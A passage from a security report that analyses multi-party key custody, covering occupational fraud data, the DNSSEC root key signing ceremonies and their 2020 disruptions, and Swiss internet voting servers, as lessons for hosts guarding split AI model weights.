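How much these gaps matter depends partly on how readily insiders work together. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) has data on this from ordinary workplace fraud, such as false invoices, theft of stock and bribery. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which fraud examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 and described in a survey.

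| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Almost half of these frauds had more than one perpetrator, which suggests that dishonest employees do not meet only by chance. Nearly a third involved at least three, so a minimum of two people seems low.

The figures do not give the probability that a custodian would agree to help steal a key. They include only frauds that somebody discovered and an examiner chose to report, and ACFE acknowledges that they do not represent all occupational fraud. They leave out colleagues who refused to take part and pairs of employees who never considered fraud. The type of crime also matters, because corruption featured in 45% of the cases and a bribe needs someone to pay it.

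If dual control stops most lone thieves, a larger share of the remaining fraud will involve accomplices, even if the total falls. Losses are higher in joint frauds, perhaps because accomplices make a fraud bigger or because a large fraud needs more people. ACFE suggests that groups find it easier to get round controls, which is plausible, but a survey of known cases cannot show which explanation is right.

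Stricter vetting of custodians would probably help only a little. Eighty-eight percent of the perpetrators had no known fraud charge or conviction, and ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026) reports that the same proportion had passed their pre-employment checks without a warning sign.

The accomplices were often outsiders. When ACFE asked who else took part, other employees made up 48% of the answers and vendors 29%. The median loss was $240,000 in cases with a vendor and $200,000 in cases with another employee. A rule about reporting lines does not cover a vendor's technician, who is not on the client's organisation chart.

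## The DNSSEC root key: who holds what and how a ceremony runs

Payment companies mostly choose key custodians from their own staff, but the operator of the DNSSEC root key, the key at the top of the Internet's naming system, also relies on outsiders.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. The root zone, the file at the top of the system, lists the servers for .org, .com, .jp and every other top-level domain. The DNSSEC extensions add digital signatures, so that a resolver (the server that looks up names for users) can check that nobody has altered an answer on the way. Signatures in the root zone authenticate .org's key, and signatures in .org authenticate example.org's key. The chain starts with a public key that resolvers already have, called the trust anchor. The matching private key is the root key. Someone who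 stole it and could also intercept traffic between a resolver and the real servers could forge an answer for any name. The thief might even get the resolver to adopt a new key permanently. *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, from the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which manages the root zone, explains that many resolvers automatically trust a new anchor if they have seen it for long enough with the current key's signature.

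### Two operators and 21 outsiders

The root zone has two signing keys. The key signing key (KSK), which is what people usually mean by "the root key", signs only the zone's list of public keys. The zone signing key (ZSK) signs everything else. In most domains one organisation manages both keys, but CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that for the root, ICANN is responsible for the KSK and Verisign for the ZSK. ICANN is the nonprofit that coordinates the naming system, and Verisign is a US company that compiles and distributes the root zone.

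ICANN's affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) carries out KSK operations, using ICANN's staff and premises. According to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), PTI also checks requested changes to the root zone. Verisign then makes the changes, and it signs the zone every day.

A thief could forge records with either key, so the two keys are not shares of one secret. A thief with the KSK could sign a zone key of their own, while one with the ZSK could sign false records directly until Verisign changed the key and PTI's last signature for the old one expired. Separate staff therefore don't raise the number of keys a forger needs, but they do ensure that if someone steals Verisign's key, the people who must sign its replacement are not the people who lost it.

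The outsiders are the trusted community representatives, volunteers from the Internet's technical community. Fourteen are Crypto Officers, seven for each of PTI's two sites, and seven are Recovery Key Share Holders, who serve both sites. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) lists them alongside the staff roles.

| Role | What the person controls | Number | May serve both sites |
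|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | The session, and a guard key to every deposit box | At least 2 per site | Yes |
| Internal Witness | Entry to the secure rooms, together with an administrator | At least 2 per site | Yes |
| System Administrator | Codes for programming the door and alarm systems | At least 2 per site | Yes |
| Safe Security Controller 1 | Combination of the equipment safe | 2 per site | No |
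| Safe Security Controller 2 | Combination of the credentials safe | 2 per site | No |
| Crypto Officer | Metal key to one deposit box | 7 per site | No |
| Recovery Key Share Holder | One share of the key that encrypts the backups | 7 in total | Yes |

If the same administrators and witnesses serve both sites, PTI can fill all the roles with 35 people, 21 of them outsiders, though it would prefer a total of 41.

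The names of the representatives are public, although the introduction to Branscombe's *Key change* (2026) refers to a "secret group". The current list in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* has 21 people from 17 countries. Three are from the United States, two are from Sweden, two are from Czechia, and the other 14 are each from a different country, including Chile, China, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Zimbabwe.

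The seven officers for the Virginia site come from seven different countries, as do the seven for the California site, none of whom is American. A government that wanted three officers from one site would therefore have to reach people from at least two other countries. Two of the Recovery Key Share Holders are American, so any five of them come from at least four countries.

The custodians come from different countries, but both sites that house the safes are in the United States. PTI's practice statement, which is subject to Californian law, lists private keys as confidential information and allows PTI to disclose confidential information in response to legal process.

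### What a Crypto Officer takes home

A Crypto Officer takes home a metal key to one safe deposit box inside PTI's safe. The officer's credential, which helps activate the HSM, stays in the box between ceremonies in a tamper-evident bag. The officer cannot open the box alone, because the Ceremony Administrator must also turn the guard key.

An officer who loses a metal key has therefore not lost any part of the root key. A thief with all seven metal keys would still have to get into PTI's safe.

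The arrangement also removes much of the risk from former custodians. When an officer retires, PTI changes the lock or assigns the successor a different box, so a copy of the old metal key is useless.

Each HSM holds the whole root key, and PTI divides the authority to use it among the officers. This is dual control on a larger scale, and it differs from splitting the key so that no single machine ever has all of it.

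### From the door to the signature

PTI holds a signing ceremony every quarter, dividing the ceremonies evenly between the two sites. Before each ceremony, Verisign sends a file with its public keys for the coming quarter. PTI's operations security staff calculate a short fingerprint of the file and confirm it with Verisign over a separate channel, such as a phone call. They also write the script the participants will follow.

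The building is divided into tiers, and participants must pass through the lower tiers to reach the higher ones. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) requires that the physical access control manager, who maintains the list of people with access, be notified before every entry. The monitoring company must treat an unannounced visit as an intrusion.

- **Tiers 1 to 3** are the areas between the street and the ceremony room. Administrators and Internal Witnesses may enter alone. Everyone else needs an escort, including the Crypto Officers and the people who know the safe combinations.
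- **Tier 4** is the ceremony room. An Internal Witness has to enter with a Ceremony Administrator or System Administrator, and the rule also applies while they are inside, so neither may leave the other there alone.
- **Tier 5** is the safe room, a cage that opens only from the ceremony room. It takes a Ceremony Administrator and an Internal Witness to enter.
- **Tier 6** consists of the two safes. One Safe Security Controller opens the equipment safe, and another opens the credentials safe.
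- **Tier 7** consists of the HSM in the equipment safe and the deposit boxes in the credentials safe. At least three of the site's seven Crypto Officers must be present before anyone opens even one box.

That makes at least seven people from four roles: an administrator, a witness, two safe controllers and three officers. The 2022 procedure calls for nine at a signing, because it adds a second Internal Witness and a System Administrator. Auditors and other outside witnesses may also attend under escort.

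The participants carry the HSM and the credentials back to the ceremony room, where the signing computer has no network connection. Three officers insert their credentials into the HSM one at a time. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN to 11223344 for every smartcard that needs one. The policy is public, so the PIN adds no secrecy.

The administrator then loads Verisign's file from portable media. The software checks that Verisign has the private keys that match the public ones, and that the file follows on from the previous request. If it can't establish that link, staff must verify the file with Verisign through a separate channel before overriding the check. The HSM then signs, and the administrator exports the result for Verisign and switches the device off. Enough officers to activate the HSM must stay while it is active. Before anyone leaves, the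 participants put the equipment and credentials into newly sealed bags and lock them away.

One ceremony provides signatures for about 90 days. PTI divides the quarter into nine slots of roughly ten days and signs a separate set of keys for each one. Each signature is valid for up to 21 days, so signatures for consecutive slots overlap. PTI must hold the ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter begins, which leaves some time to deal with a failed ceremony.

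The latest ceremony took place in Culpeper, Virginia, on 12 November 2026 and was scheduled to last four and a half hours. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the script with the participants' annotations, footage from three audit cameras, the logs and the signing computer's operating system. According to the times in the log file names, the first signing run came about 85 minutes after the scheduled start, and the fourth came 14 minutes after the first. Most of a ceremony is spent getting the key out and showing that nobody did anything with it except sign.

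### If the staff forced the boxes

The requirement for seven people gives less protection against PTI's own staff than it appears to. One Ceremony Administrator, one Internal Witness and one controller for each safe can together reach the HSM and the fronts of the deposit boxes. With a drill, these four could force the boxes open without the officers' metal keys, and PTI's own procedure for an officer whose key is unavailable begins with forcing the box open. The PIN would not stop them either, because it is published.

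But they would leave broken locks and torn bags, and the cameras would record them. They would also have to get the visit approved or finish before security guards arrived. The outsiders' keys therefore make it very hard for staff to use the root key secretly, but only delay staff who don't mind being caught. PTI estimates that the chance of a corrupt group is below one in a million, but that estimate is for the full combinations of people, not for four employees with tools.

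Detecting a theft matters a great deal because a stolen signing key is valuable only while resolvers trust it. PTI says it can produce an interim trust anchor within 48 hours of an emergency, although resolver operators around the world would still have to install it. Nobody can revoke stolen model weights, so a safeguard that mainly reveals a theft afterwards would be much less useful for protecting them.

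### Restoring the key from a backup

PTI keeps encrypted backups of the root key in the equipment safes at both sites. It uses threshold sharing to split the key that encrypts them into seven shares, and five of the seven Recovery Key Share Holders have to bring theirs to rebuild that key.

Unlike a Crypto Officer, a Recovery Key Share Holder keeps the share, which is on a smartcard in a tamper-evident bag, in a bank deposit box or somewhere similar. Once a year the holder proves that the share is still there. *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, a guide for volunteers, also lists a trip to a ceremony about every five years to test or update the card.

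Restoring the root key takes at least eight people. Five are holders, and the other three are a Ceremony Administrator, an Internal Witness and a controller for the equipment safe, who are needed to reach the encrypted backup.

The two thresholds reflect how often PTI needs each group. Activation happens every quarter and requires three of seven officers, so a ceremony can go ahead with four absent. PTI should almost never have to rebuild the backup key, so it can require five of seven holders. If holders lose more than two shares, PTI can issue a new set as long as it still has a working HSM, but all seven holders must attend.

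In an emergency, representatives should be able to reach a site within roughly 48 to 72 hours, though no contract obliges them to come. This probably helps their independence, since PTI has little leverage over them, but it also makes their availability depend on goodwill and open borders, as PTI found in 2020.

An officer's successor gets a new lock, but a share holder's successor normally receives the same share in the same sealed bag. The bag and the card's own defences are then the only assurance that the previous holder did not copy the share.

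### Rules that keep the roles apart

PTI's practice statement allows each trusted person only one trusted role. An Internal Witness cannot also know a safe combination, and a Crypto Officer cannot also hold a recovery share. Without this rule, four or five people could fill seven roles in a ceremony.

The rule concerns a person's current roles. The payment card rules also cover components that someone held in the past, but PTI's documents contain no general equivalent. No name on IANA's lists of current and retired officers and share holders appears in more than one position, so the problem has not come up among the representatives. PTI also changes a safe's combination when it replaces one of the controllers.

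Crypto Officers and Recovery Key Share Holders must come from "organizationally separate parties" with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. This could mean that each representative must come from a different organisation, or only that they must all be independent of the three operators. The key management policy supports the stricter reading for the recovery shares, because it prohibits any person or organisation from ever holding the complete key, but that would still allow two share holders to have the same employer. IANA's public list does not name employers, so it does not show whether any representatives share one.

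The wording about affiliation also varies. IANA's page for candidates excludes people who are "directly affiliated" with the operators, which seems to allow someone who sits on an ICANN committee or whose employer does business with Verisign.

Nobody may take part in multi-person access to both the KSK and the ZSK. This rule forbids overlap between the staffs of two separate companies, so it is very close to one that two weight-share hosts would need. Checking it requires comparing PTI's list with Verisign's. PTI's access control manager reviews the staff roles every year, but the practice statement does not describe a joint comparison. The public list helps with the representatives, because a colleague at Verisign could recognise a name on it.

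Auditors may not take part in multi-person control of either key. PTI hires a public accounting firm for an annual audit. The firm must be independent of PTI, ICANN, Verisign and Verisign's auditor, so that no single firm sees the weaknesses of both PTI and Verisign. The payment card rules do not rule out a shared supplier of this kind.

None of these rules covers reporting lines, so the administrator, the witness and both safe controllers may all work for the same manager. The payment card industry forbids this arrangement among people who could together form a key. Such a rule would be most useful for these four employees, who could reach the safes.

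### Choosing and vetting the representatives

IANA asks the technical community for statements of interest and considers them when a position becomes vacant. It also keeps a reserve of vetted people, currently 12. Five of them are American and three are Dutch, so the representatives may come from fewer countries as people from the reserve replace current ones.

The practice statement provides for limited terms, but four of the 21 representatives have served since 2010. Long service means fewer former holders to worry about, but it also gives an outsider more years to identify and approach the same person, and gives the representatives more time to get to know PTI's staff and one another.

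IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) requires a background check before anyone takes a trusted role and at least every five years afterwards. ICANN's human resources department arranges the check through an outside company. It covers criminal history, professional references and finances. Grounds for rejection include fraud or tax convictions in the past five years, any conviction for computer crime or violence, and a recent pattern of unpaid debts.

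The candidates come from 17 countries, and national laws sometimes prevent parts of the check, in which case PTI may ask for more references. Representatives also sign a declaration that they have not been investigated for or convicted of fraud or similar dishonesty in the past 15 years.

These checks screen each person individually for reasons to be dishonest. Like the payment card rules, they don't cover friendships or debts between representatives. The technical community around the DNS is fairly small, so some representatives probably know each other well. ICANN's involvement in the vetting is another weakness, because the outsiders are there partly to watch ICANN and its affiliate.

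### New devices and the 2026 rollover

In April 2023 PTI learned that the manufacturer of its Keyper PLUS HSMs would stop making them and offer no successor. The devices could not export the root key in a form that another company's HSM could read. As ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains, PTI therefore had to create a new key on Thales Luna HSMs and get every validating resolver to trust it.

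Setting up the new devices also changed who held what. The plan required all seven officers for the Virginia site and all seven Recovery Key Share Holders to attend in person. The officers for the California site collected their credentials at a later session.

The old devices used different activation credentials at each site. The new ones use identical credentials in Virginia and California, so a thief could combine two from one site with a different one from the other. ICANN considered this acceptable because the metal keys still tie each officer to one site.

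The plan also gave every representative, including the Recovery Key Share Holders, a full set of credentials. These holders keep theirs outside PTI's buildings. On a literal reading, three of them could supply the three officer credentials needed to activate an HSM. To reach the device, they would need only an administrator, a witness and a controller for the equipment safe, so six people could activate it instead of seven. The plan does not discuss this, and the devices' configuration may rule it out.

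The new backup key, which ICANN calls the domain key, raises a related problem. The officers' sets include credentials for this key, and five officers can use theirs to rebuild it. Those credentials are in the deposit boxes, so PTI's safe at each site contains all seven credentials. PTI complies with the ban on any organisation holding the complete key only if a credential in a locked box counts as held by the officer rather than by PTI.

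The new HSMs also meet a lower level of the US government's security standard. ICANN said the main difference is that they lack active tamper monitoring, which erases the key if someone breaks into the case, even when the device has no outside power. It argued that it would respond to a break-in the same way with or without this monitoring, and that the batteries the monitoring needs can fail. Still, the change makes the key's protection depend more on the safes and the people around them.

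The new key had to travel from one site to the other before PTI could use it. Only staff with a trusted role may carry key material between sites. When PTI sends temporary shares of a backup key, it divides them among several couriers so that no single courier can rebuild the key, and the couriers should not travel together. If anyone loses track of a package, PTI has to treat the new key as compromised and may never put it into service.

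PTI switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, says ICANN reported that the switch was complete as planned and was assessing reports of some affected systems. PTI will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. ICANN plans to destroy its last copies later that year, and until then both sites must guard two generations of keys and credentials.

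PTI also prepared for failure. At the November ceremony, the participants signed four alternative sets of keys, some to continue with the new key and others to back out. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) shows the same precaution in August. The alternatives let PTI reverse course without recalling three officers at short notice, but someone had to look after valid signatures that PTI might never use.

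### The 2008 proposal for several key operators

A 2008 proposal, made two years before the first ceremonies, would have given shares of the root key to several separate operators, enough of whom would have had to cooperate to sign. Instead, each of the root's keys has one operator. PTI's practice statement traces the role of the community representatives to a later proposal, from April 2010.

The 2008 proposal is closer to what split model weights would need. Each operator would have had its own building, staff and safes, so four corrupt employees at one operator would have obtained only one share. Today both sites hold the whole key, so an attacker can target the weaker site.

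PTI's current practice statement and key management policy do not explain why the root has only one KSK operator, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Staffing was probably one. PTI's procedure requires ten staff for a site, not counting the Crypto Officers, so five operators with no staff in common would need 50 people, each with background checks and training, for a task that takes one afternoon a quarter.

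The cryptography would also have been harder. To avoid rebuilding the whole key for each signature, the operators would have had to compute signatures jointly from their shares, which requires different methods from those in PTI's ceremonies. More organisations could also have missed a deadline, and without fresh signatures, resolvers that check DNSSEC would eventually reject the root zone's data.

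The community representatives provide some of the same independence at much lower cost because they don't need buildings or staff of their own. They can watch everything that happens to the key because it is active for only a few minutes at a time, so the hosts of a model that runs all day could not copy this arrangement directly.

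## The DNSSEC root key: the odds of collusion, the ceremonies of 2020 and the cost

PTI estimates the risk of collusion in its practice statement. It assumes that 5% of trusted people are dishonest and puts the chance of finding a collaborating group, in any of the combinations that give access to the key, below one in a million. PTI gave the same estimate in the November 2020 edition and did not change it when it later added another combination of people to the list.

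### The sum behind the estimate

PTI publishes the result without the working. The reconstruction below is therefore not PTI's, although it uses PTI's thresholds and its 5%.

Activating the key takes at least three of a site's seven Crypto Officers. If each officer is dishonest with probability 0.05, independently of the others, the chance that exactly three are dishonest is 35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.0036. The 35 is the number of ways to choose three people from seven. Including the cases where four or more are dishonest, the chance of at least three is about 0.0038.

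Each of the two safes has two controllers, either of whom can open it. The chance that at least one of a safe's two controllers is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. The chance that a particular administrator or witness is dishonest is 0.05.

| Who has to be dishonest | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least 3 of 7 Crypto Officers | 0.0038 |
| Either controller of the equipment safe | 0.0975 |
| Either controller of the credentials safe | 0.0975 |
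| One named Ceremony Administrator | 0.05 |
| One named Internal Witness | 0.05 |
| All of the above (the product) | 0.00000009 |

The product is about 9 in 100 million, well below PTI's limit. Restoring the key from a backup requires five of the seven Recovery Key Share Holders, so the chance of a corrupt group is even lower, between one and two in a billion.

But a conspirator may have several administrators and witnesses to choose from. PTI wants at least two of each at every site, and if either person in each role will do, the chance rises to about one in 3 million. If any of four people in each role will do, it is 1.2 in a million, which is over the limit. A conspirator can also choose between two sites, which roughly doubles each of these chances. Training more staff makes it easier to hold a ceremony when somebody is ill, but it also gives a conspirator more people to approach.

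The result is even more sensitive to the 5% dishonesty rate, which PTI does not explain. At 10%, the original calculation gives 9 in a million, about a hundred times as much, and at 1% it gives roughly one in 740 billion. Five percent looks like a deliberately pessimistic round number, since it would mean about one dishonest person among the 21 representatives. The calculation is also pessimistic because it assumes that dishonest people are already conspiring, when they would first have to find each other without approaching an honest colleague by mistake.

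### One cause that reaches everyone

Multiplying the chances is correct only if the people are independent of one another. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single actor could coerce or deceive everyone needed to use the key. This figure is only an illustration, and no data support it. It is about 1,100 times the chance of independent collusion, so requiring four officers instead of three would reduce the total risk by less than a tenth of one percent, even though it would make independent collusion 19 times less likely.

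PTI's estimate holds only if the chance of any such common cause is below about 9 in 10 million. Experience can't establish a number that small. Even if the chance of theft were 1 in 100 at every ceremony, 63 ceremonies without a theft would be slightly more likely than not.

A manager in charge of the administrator, the witness and both safe controllers could be a common cause, just as a foreign intelligence service could. If that manager is dishonest with probability 0.05 and can get all four to go along, a single 0.05 replaces the four staff figures in the table. The chance of collusion becomes 0.05 × 0.0038, or about 2 in 10,000, roughly 2,000 times the original result. The chance that four corrupt employees force the deposit boxes without the officers is about 9 in 100,000, even if everyone is independent and there are only two administrators and two witnesses to choose from.

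The question of coercion came up early. ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) asked the public how well the system of representatives was working. In a reply with the same title, Moonesamy (2014), a Crypto Officer for the California site, mentioned that someone at a public discussion had asked whether the threat model covered coercion. Moonesamy left it to ICANN to decide whether this was an issue. The 5% assumption does not cover coercion, because an honest officer whose family is under threat may behave like a dishonest one.

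Deception needs even fewer accomplices. All the participants follow one script and rely on one signing computer, so a person who tampered with its software could fool a room full of honest people. PTI addresses part of this problem well by publishing the computer's operating system and a digital fingerprint of the file, so people outside the room can examine the software. This check works even if the participants know one another.

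### Which overlaps the rules reduce

| Overlap | What reduces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Representatives must have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign | PTI and ICANN supply the staff for all the other roles |
| Country | Representatives come from many countries | Both sites are in the United States |
| Social circle | No specific rule | Representatives come from one technical community and meet at ceremonies |
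| Building | Entry in pairs, cameras, officers' own metal keys | The officers' credentials are in PTI's safes |

The representatives are also less spread out across countries than the public list suggests. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, the list gives each person's citizenship, which can differ from their country of residence. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020), from a special board meeting that April, record that three of the seven officers for the Virginia site were based in the United States. Three is the threshold, so one government could then have reached enough officers within its own territory.

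The minutes also mention one company that provides the premises for the key facilities. The wording suggests that this company is the landlord of both sites. If so, it could deny everyone access to both buildings, although it cannot open the safes.

ICANN's advisory committee for Internet users, ALAC (2014), asked for a constant duty to disclose potential conflicts of interest, at least for representatives who serve indefinitely. Disclosure would probably reveal a shared employer or a consulting contract more often than a social tie such as friendship.

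Because the credentials stay in PTI's building, the officers check the tamper-evident bags for damage to tell whether anyone has used them between ceremonies. Kolkman (2014), in *Comment to TCR DNSSEC Keysigning*, calculated that at least five of the seven officers have to do this. Activating the key takes three credentials. If five bags are intact, a thief can have used at most two, but if only four officers are present, three bags go unchecked and a thief could have used all three.

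The ceremonies did not require five officers, and ICANN was aiming for four at each. Kolkman warned that, because each site is used only twice a year, a theft might go unnoticed for a year if the same three officers missed two ceremonies in a row. PTI could inspect the absent officers' bags on camera, but then the officers would be relying on the people they are supposed to be checking.

### February 2020: the safe

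PTI had planned its 40th ceremony for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo, California. The day before, one of the safes would not open. In a comment on Schneier's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020), PTI's president, Kim Davies, explained that the staff were opening the safe to replace its lock, which they had already marked for maintenance. Some of the representatives were there, so the staff were not alone with the safe.

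Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, told subscribers that this was the first postponement in ten years and that PTI might move the ceremony to Virginia, where it had a complete replica of the site. The officers who had flown to California had no metal keys for the boxes in Virginia, so moving would have meant calling in at least three other people from around the world.

PTI chose to repair the safe. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020), a specialist locksmith drilled for about 20 hours while staff took turns guarding the site and the visitors stayed three extra nights in hotels. The safe was open by the afternoon of 15 February, and Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the ceremony would start at 4 p.m. local time, about three days late.

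Judging by this episode, someone without the combination needs a specialist, two working days and a lot of noise to open a safe, which makes a secret break-in very unlikely. But an accident can also put a stranger beside the safe for hours, as it did here. The locksmith had no trusted role, so the protection came from the people watching.

Three days fitted easily into PTI's margin of at least 33 days. If the key were lost for good, PTI estimates that in the worst case it would discover the loss only at the ceremony where it needed the key. It would then have up to 48 hours to publish a new trust anchor, and resolver operators would get at least 30 days to install it. Together, these steps would take up 32 of the 33 days.

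### April 2020: no travel

Spreading the officers around the world makes them hard to corrupt as a group, but it also made them almost impossible to assemble in the spring of 2020. The next ceremony was due in Virginia on 23 April. Without new signatures, resolvers that check DNSSEC would have started rejecting the root zone's data in July, and ICANN's board papers described this as a "widespread catastrophic failure of the DNS".

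In March, Davies put the alternatives to a mailing list for DNS operators. One was to use three officers' credentials without the officers present, either by collecting their metal keys in advance or by drilling open the deposit boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected that this would shatter confidence in the system of representatives. ICANN settled on four options and ranked them by preference.

| Option | Who would take part | Who could decide to go to the next option |
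|---|---|---|
| A | The usual participants, in Virginia | The head of IANA services |
| B | Staff and officers already in the United States | ICANN's president, if B could not happen by 8 May |
| C | Staff and contractors in Los Angeles, with no officers present | ICANN's board, if C could not happen by 19 June |
| D | Nobody: ICANN would stop signing the root zone | – |

Option B needed all three US-based officers for the Virginia site, but only two could come on 23 April. Option D would have meant persuading resolver operators everywhere to switch off DNSSEC checks at short notice. ICANN went ahead with option C and moved the ceremony to California, where its staff were.

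Four officers each wrapped their metal key in opaque material, sealed it in a tamper-evident bag and sent it to a different ICANN employee near Los Angeles. *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* (Davies, 2020) called these employees "trusted surrogates". The employees were to keep the bags sealed until the ceremony, so that the officers could see on a video stream that the keys were as they had left them. Afterwards, four employees were to wrap the keys again and arrange separately for couriers to return them.

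This was a sensible way to handle the keys, because the wrapping hid their shape in transit and no single employee had enough of them to meet the threshold. But once the bags were open, the employees could have copied the keys before sending them back. PTI could deal with that risk by changing the locks on the boxes.

ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* put the number of people inside the facility at seven. The Register reported that the officers were to follow remotely from Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the US east coast, and could raise concerns through a separate chat. The outside auditor also watched remotely. ICANN published the scripts, logs and audit footage as usual.

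An officer watching by video can object while something is happening, which is better than reading a log a week later. But the officer sees only what the camera shows and cannot feel for a small cut in a plastic bag. In 2014 Moonesamy described checking the material for tampering as a personal responsibility of each officer that requires taking part. In April 2020 the officers had to leave that check to ICANN's employees.

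Besides letting the officers stay away, ICANN had the participants produce nine months of signatures instead of three, so that it would not need another ceremony until early 2021. This took very little extra time, as the log names in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) suggest that the three signing runs began within 13 minutes of one another. Storing the extra signatures was awkward because Verisign's future keys now had valid signatures months before anyone needed them. ICANN kept these signatures and released them to Verisign on the normal schedule.

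On 6 April, ICANN's Policy Management Authority, an internal committee, revised the practice statement to allow the four options. Ten days later the board approved the plan, and every member present voted in favour. ICANN wanted the support of the representatives, the auditor, Verisign, a review committee and two mailing lists, and consulted them all. But the representatives had no vote, and if they had refused to send their keys, ICANN could still have drilled open their safe deposit boxes.

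ICANN was open about this, and the minutes describe the sites as "expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies" in a disaster. PTI has since kept the exception in its practice statement. After declaring a disaster, it may depart from the normal controls as far as signing requires, if its management consents and it documents and announces the changes. Only the advance signatures need another company's agreement, because executives of both PTI and Verisign must approve them.

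The formula behind the one-in-a-million estimate doesn't help in judging this arrangement, because it counts people without accounting for who employs them. If only the four employees with metal keys count, the chance that at least three of them are dishonest is about 0.0005, compared with 0.0038 for at least three of seven officers. By that measure the April ceremony was about eight times safer than a normal one, although everyone who held a key worked for the same organisation.

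The pandemic also exposed common causes that could have locked everybody out. ICANN's board considered that the landlord might close the building or a government might forbid the gathering, and ICANN had to get a waiver to enter the site. The safe room was also a problem because it measures about 6 by 12 feet and three people have to be inside at once, Davies told TechTarget.

ICANN very likely made the right choice, since the alternative was to break DNSSEC for everyone. Still, the operator could waive the requirement that outsiders be present when the service was at stake. Hosts holding shares of model weights would also be tempted to waive such a requirement during an outage, and probably more often, because they would have no equivalent of months of signatures in reserve.

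### What the ceremonies cost

A ceremony typically takes three to four hours, according to IANA, though the first took about eight. Filip's slides on the ceremonies describe one in May 2022 that replaced the officers' cards and took 14 people six hours, or 84 person-hours.

Preparation takes much longer. ICANN starts planning six months before the ceremony and usually announces the date about two months later. Officers have to arrange their travel at least 60 days ahead, or 90 if they want help with a visa. PTI calls more than three officers each time in case a flight is late. Four officers at each of the year's four ceremonies make 16 trips in total. IANA's *Travel Support for Trusted Community Representatives* advises them to arrive a day or two early and leave the day after, so the volunteers give up roughly 50 to 60 days a year between them.

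The representatives also have duties between ceremonies. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, they must always have valid travel documents in case PTI calls an emergency ceremony. Officers must immediately report anything that may have compromised their metal key, and when they retire they attend a last ceremony to hand over to a successor. For their yearly proof of custody, Recovery Key Share Holders typically send a photograph of the share with a secret phrase from PTI. People in the backup pool, who may never be appointed, confirm every year that they are still available, keep their travel documents valid and go through the same background checks.

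ICANN pays for an economy flight and a hotel, plus a $300 stipend per ceremony and up to $200 towards a visa. It does not publish a total. If the flight and hotel averaged $2,500, which is only a guess, 16 trips would cost about $45,000 a year including the stipends.

Until 2014 ICANN gave the representatives no money because it thought that paying them might compromise their independence. Moonesamy could not afford to attend the February 2012 ceremony and told the consultation that the arrangement could not last. Moonesamy pointed out that the audit firm still counts as independent although ICANN pays it, and argued that a plane ticket and a cheap hotel should not disqualify an officer. Levy (2014), in *A response to: Trusted Community Representation for Root KSK*, agreed that many representatives' funding had dried up, but wanted the money to come from outside ICANN, with donors and recipients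 unaware of each other's identities. Kolkman wanted an independent body to distribute the money. ALAC's members were divided between an external fund and leaving things as they were.

ICANN began reimbursing the representatives itself that year, so it now pays the travel costs of the people who observe it. This is a weakness in principle, but probably a small one. Reimbursed travel is unlikely to persuade anyone to betray the root key, and representatives can still pay their own way. Unpaid travel also harmed independence more than it protected it, because it favoured people who had rich employers or lived near the site, and officers who did not attend could not check the bags.

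The buildings and staff must cost far more. PTI has to run at least two complete sites with equivalent security. After a disaster at one, it must be able to restore essential operations within 48 hours and recover fully at the other within a week. An outside auditor follows every ceremony. PTI reviews the logs each time, keeps them on site for at least a year and then archives them for at least ten more.

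The cost of these arrangements is not public. In its figures for the 2025 fiscal year, ICANN put all the IANA functions at the equivalent of 19 full-time staff and $5.3 million, of which $4.1 million was for personnel. These functions include work unrelated to the root key, such as allocating blocks of Internet addresses. The representatives' travel may come under a separate $2.6 million line for community travel, and Verisign bears its own costs for the other key. On the guess above, flying in the outsiders costs less than 1% of what ICANN spends on the IANA functions.

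## Swiss internet voting: a law against access to two key shares, and the 2025 audit

Swiss law forbids anyone with access to one of the four servers that protect an online ballot from having access to any of the other three. This includes the technicians who install the hardware. The payment card rules are looser because they let one custodian hold two shares of a key if rebuilding the key requires a third.

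Switzerland has run trials of internet voting since 2004. The 26 cantons organise the ballots, and the Federal Chancellery, the government's administrative office, sets the security rules and authorises each ballot. Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, is the only supplier of a voting system. Five cantons used it on 29 November 2026, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026). The trials are still limited to 30% of a canton's voters and 10% of the country's, not counting Swiss citizens abroad and people with disabilities (Fichter, *Die Post lagert Teile von eVoting an Swisscom aus*, 2026).

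### Four servers and the canton's part of the key

A voter's device encrypts the vote before sending it to Swiss Post. *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (Adamiste, 2025) describes two jobs for the four servers, called online control components. While voting is open, they generate return codes. The voter compares the code on the screen with the one on a polling card sent by post, and a mismatch means the system received a different vote. After voting closes, each component shuffles the encrypted votes, so that nobody can trace them to voters, and partly decrypts them.

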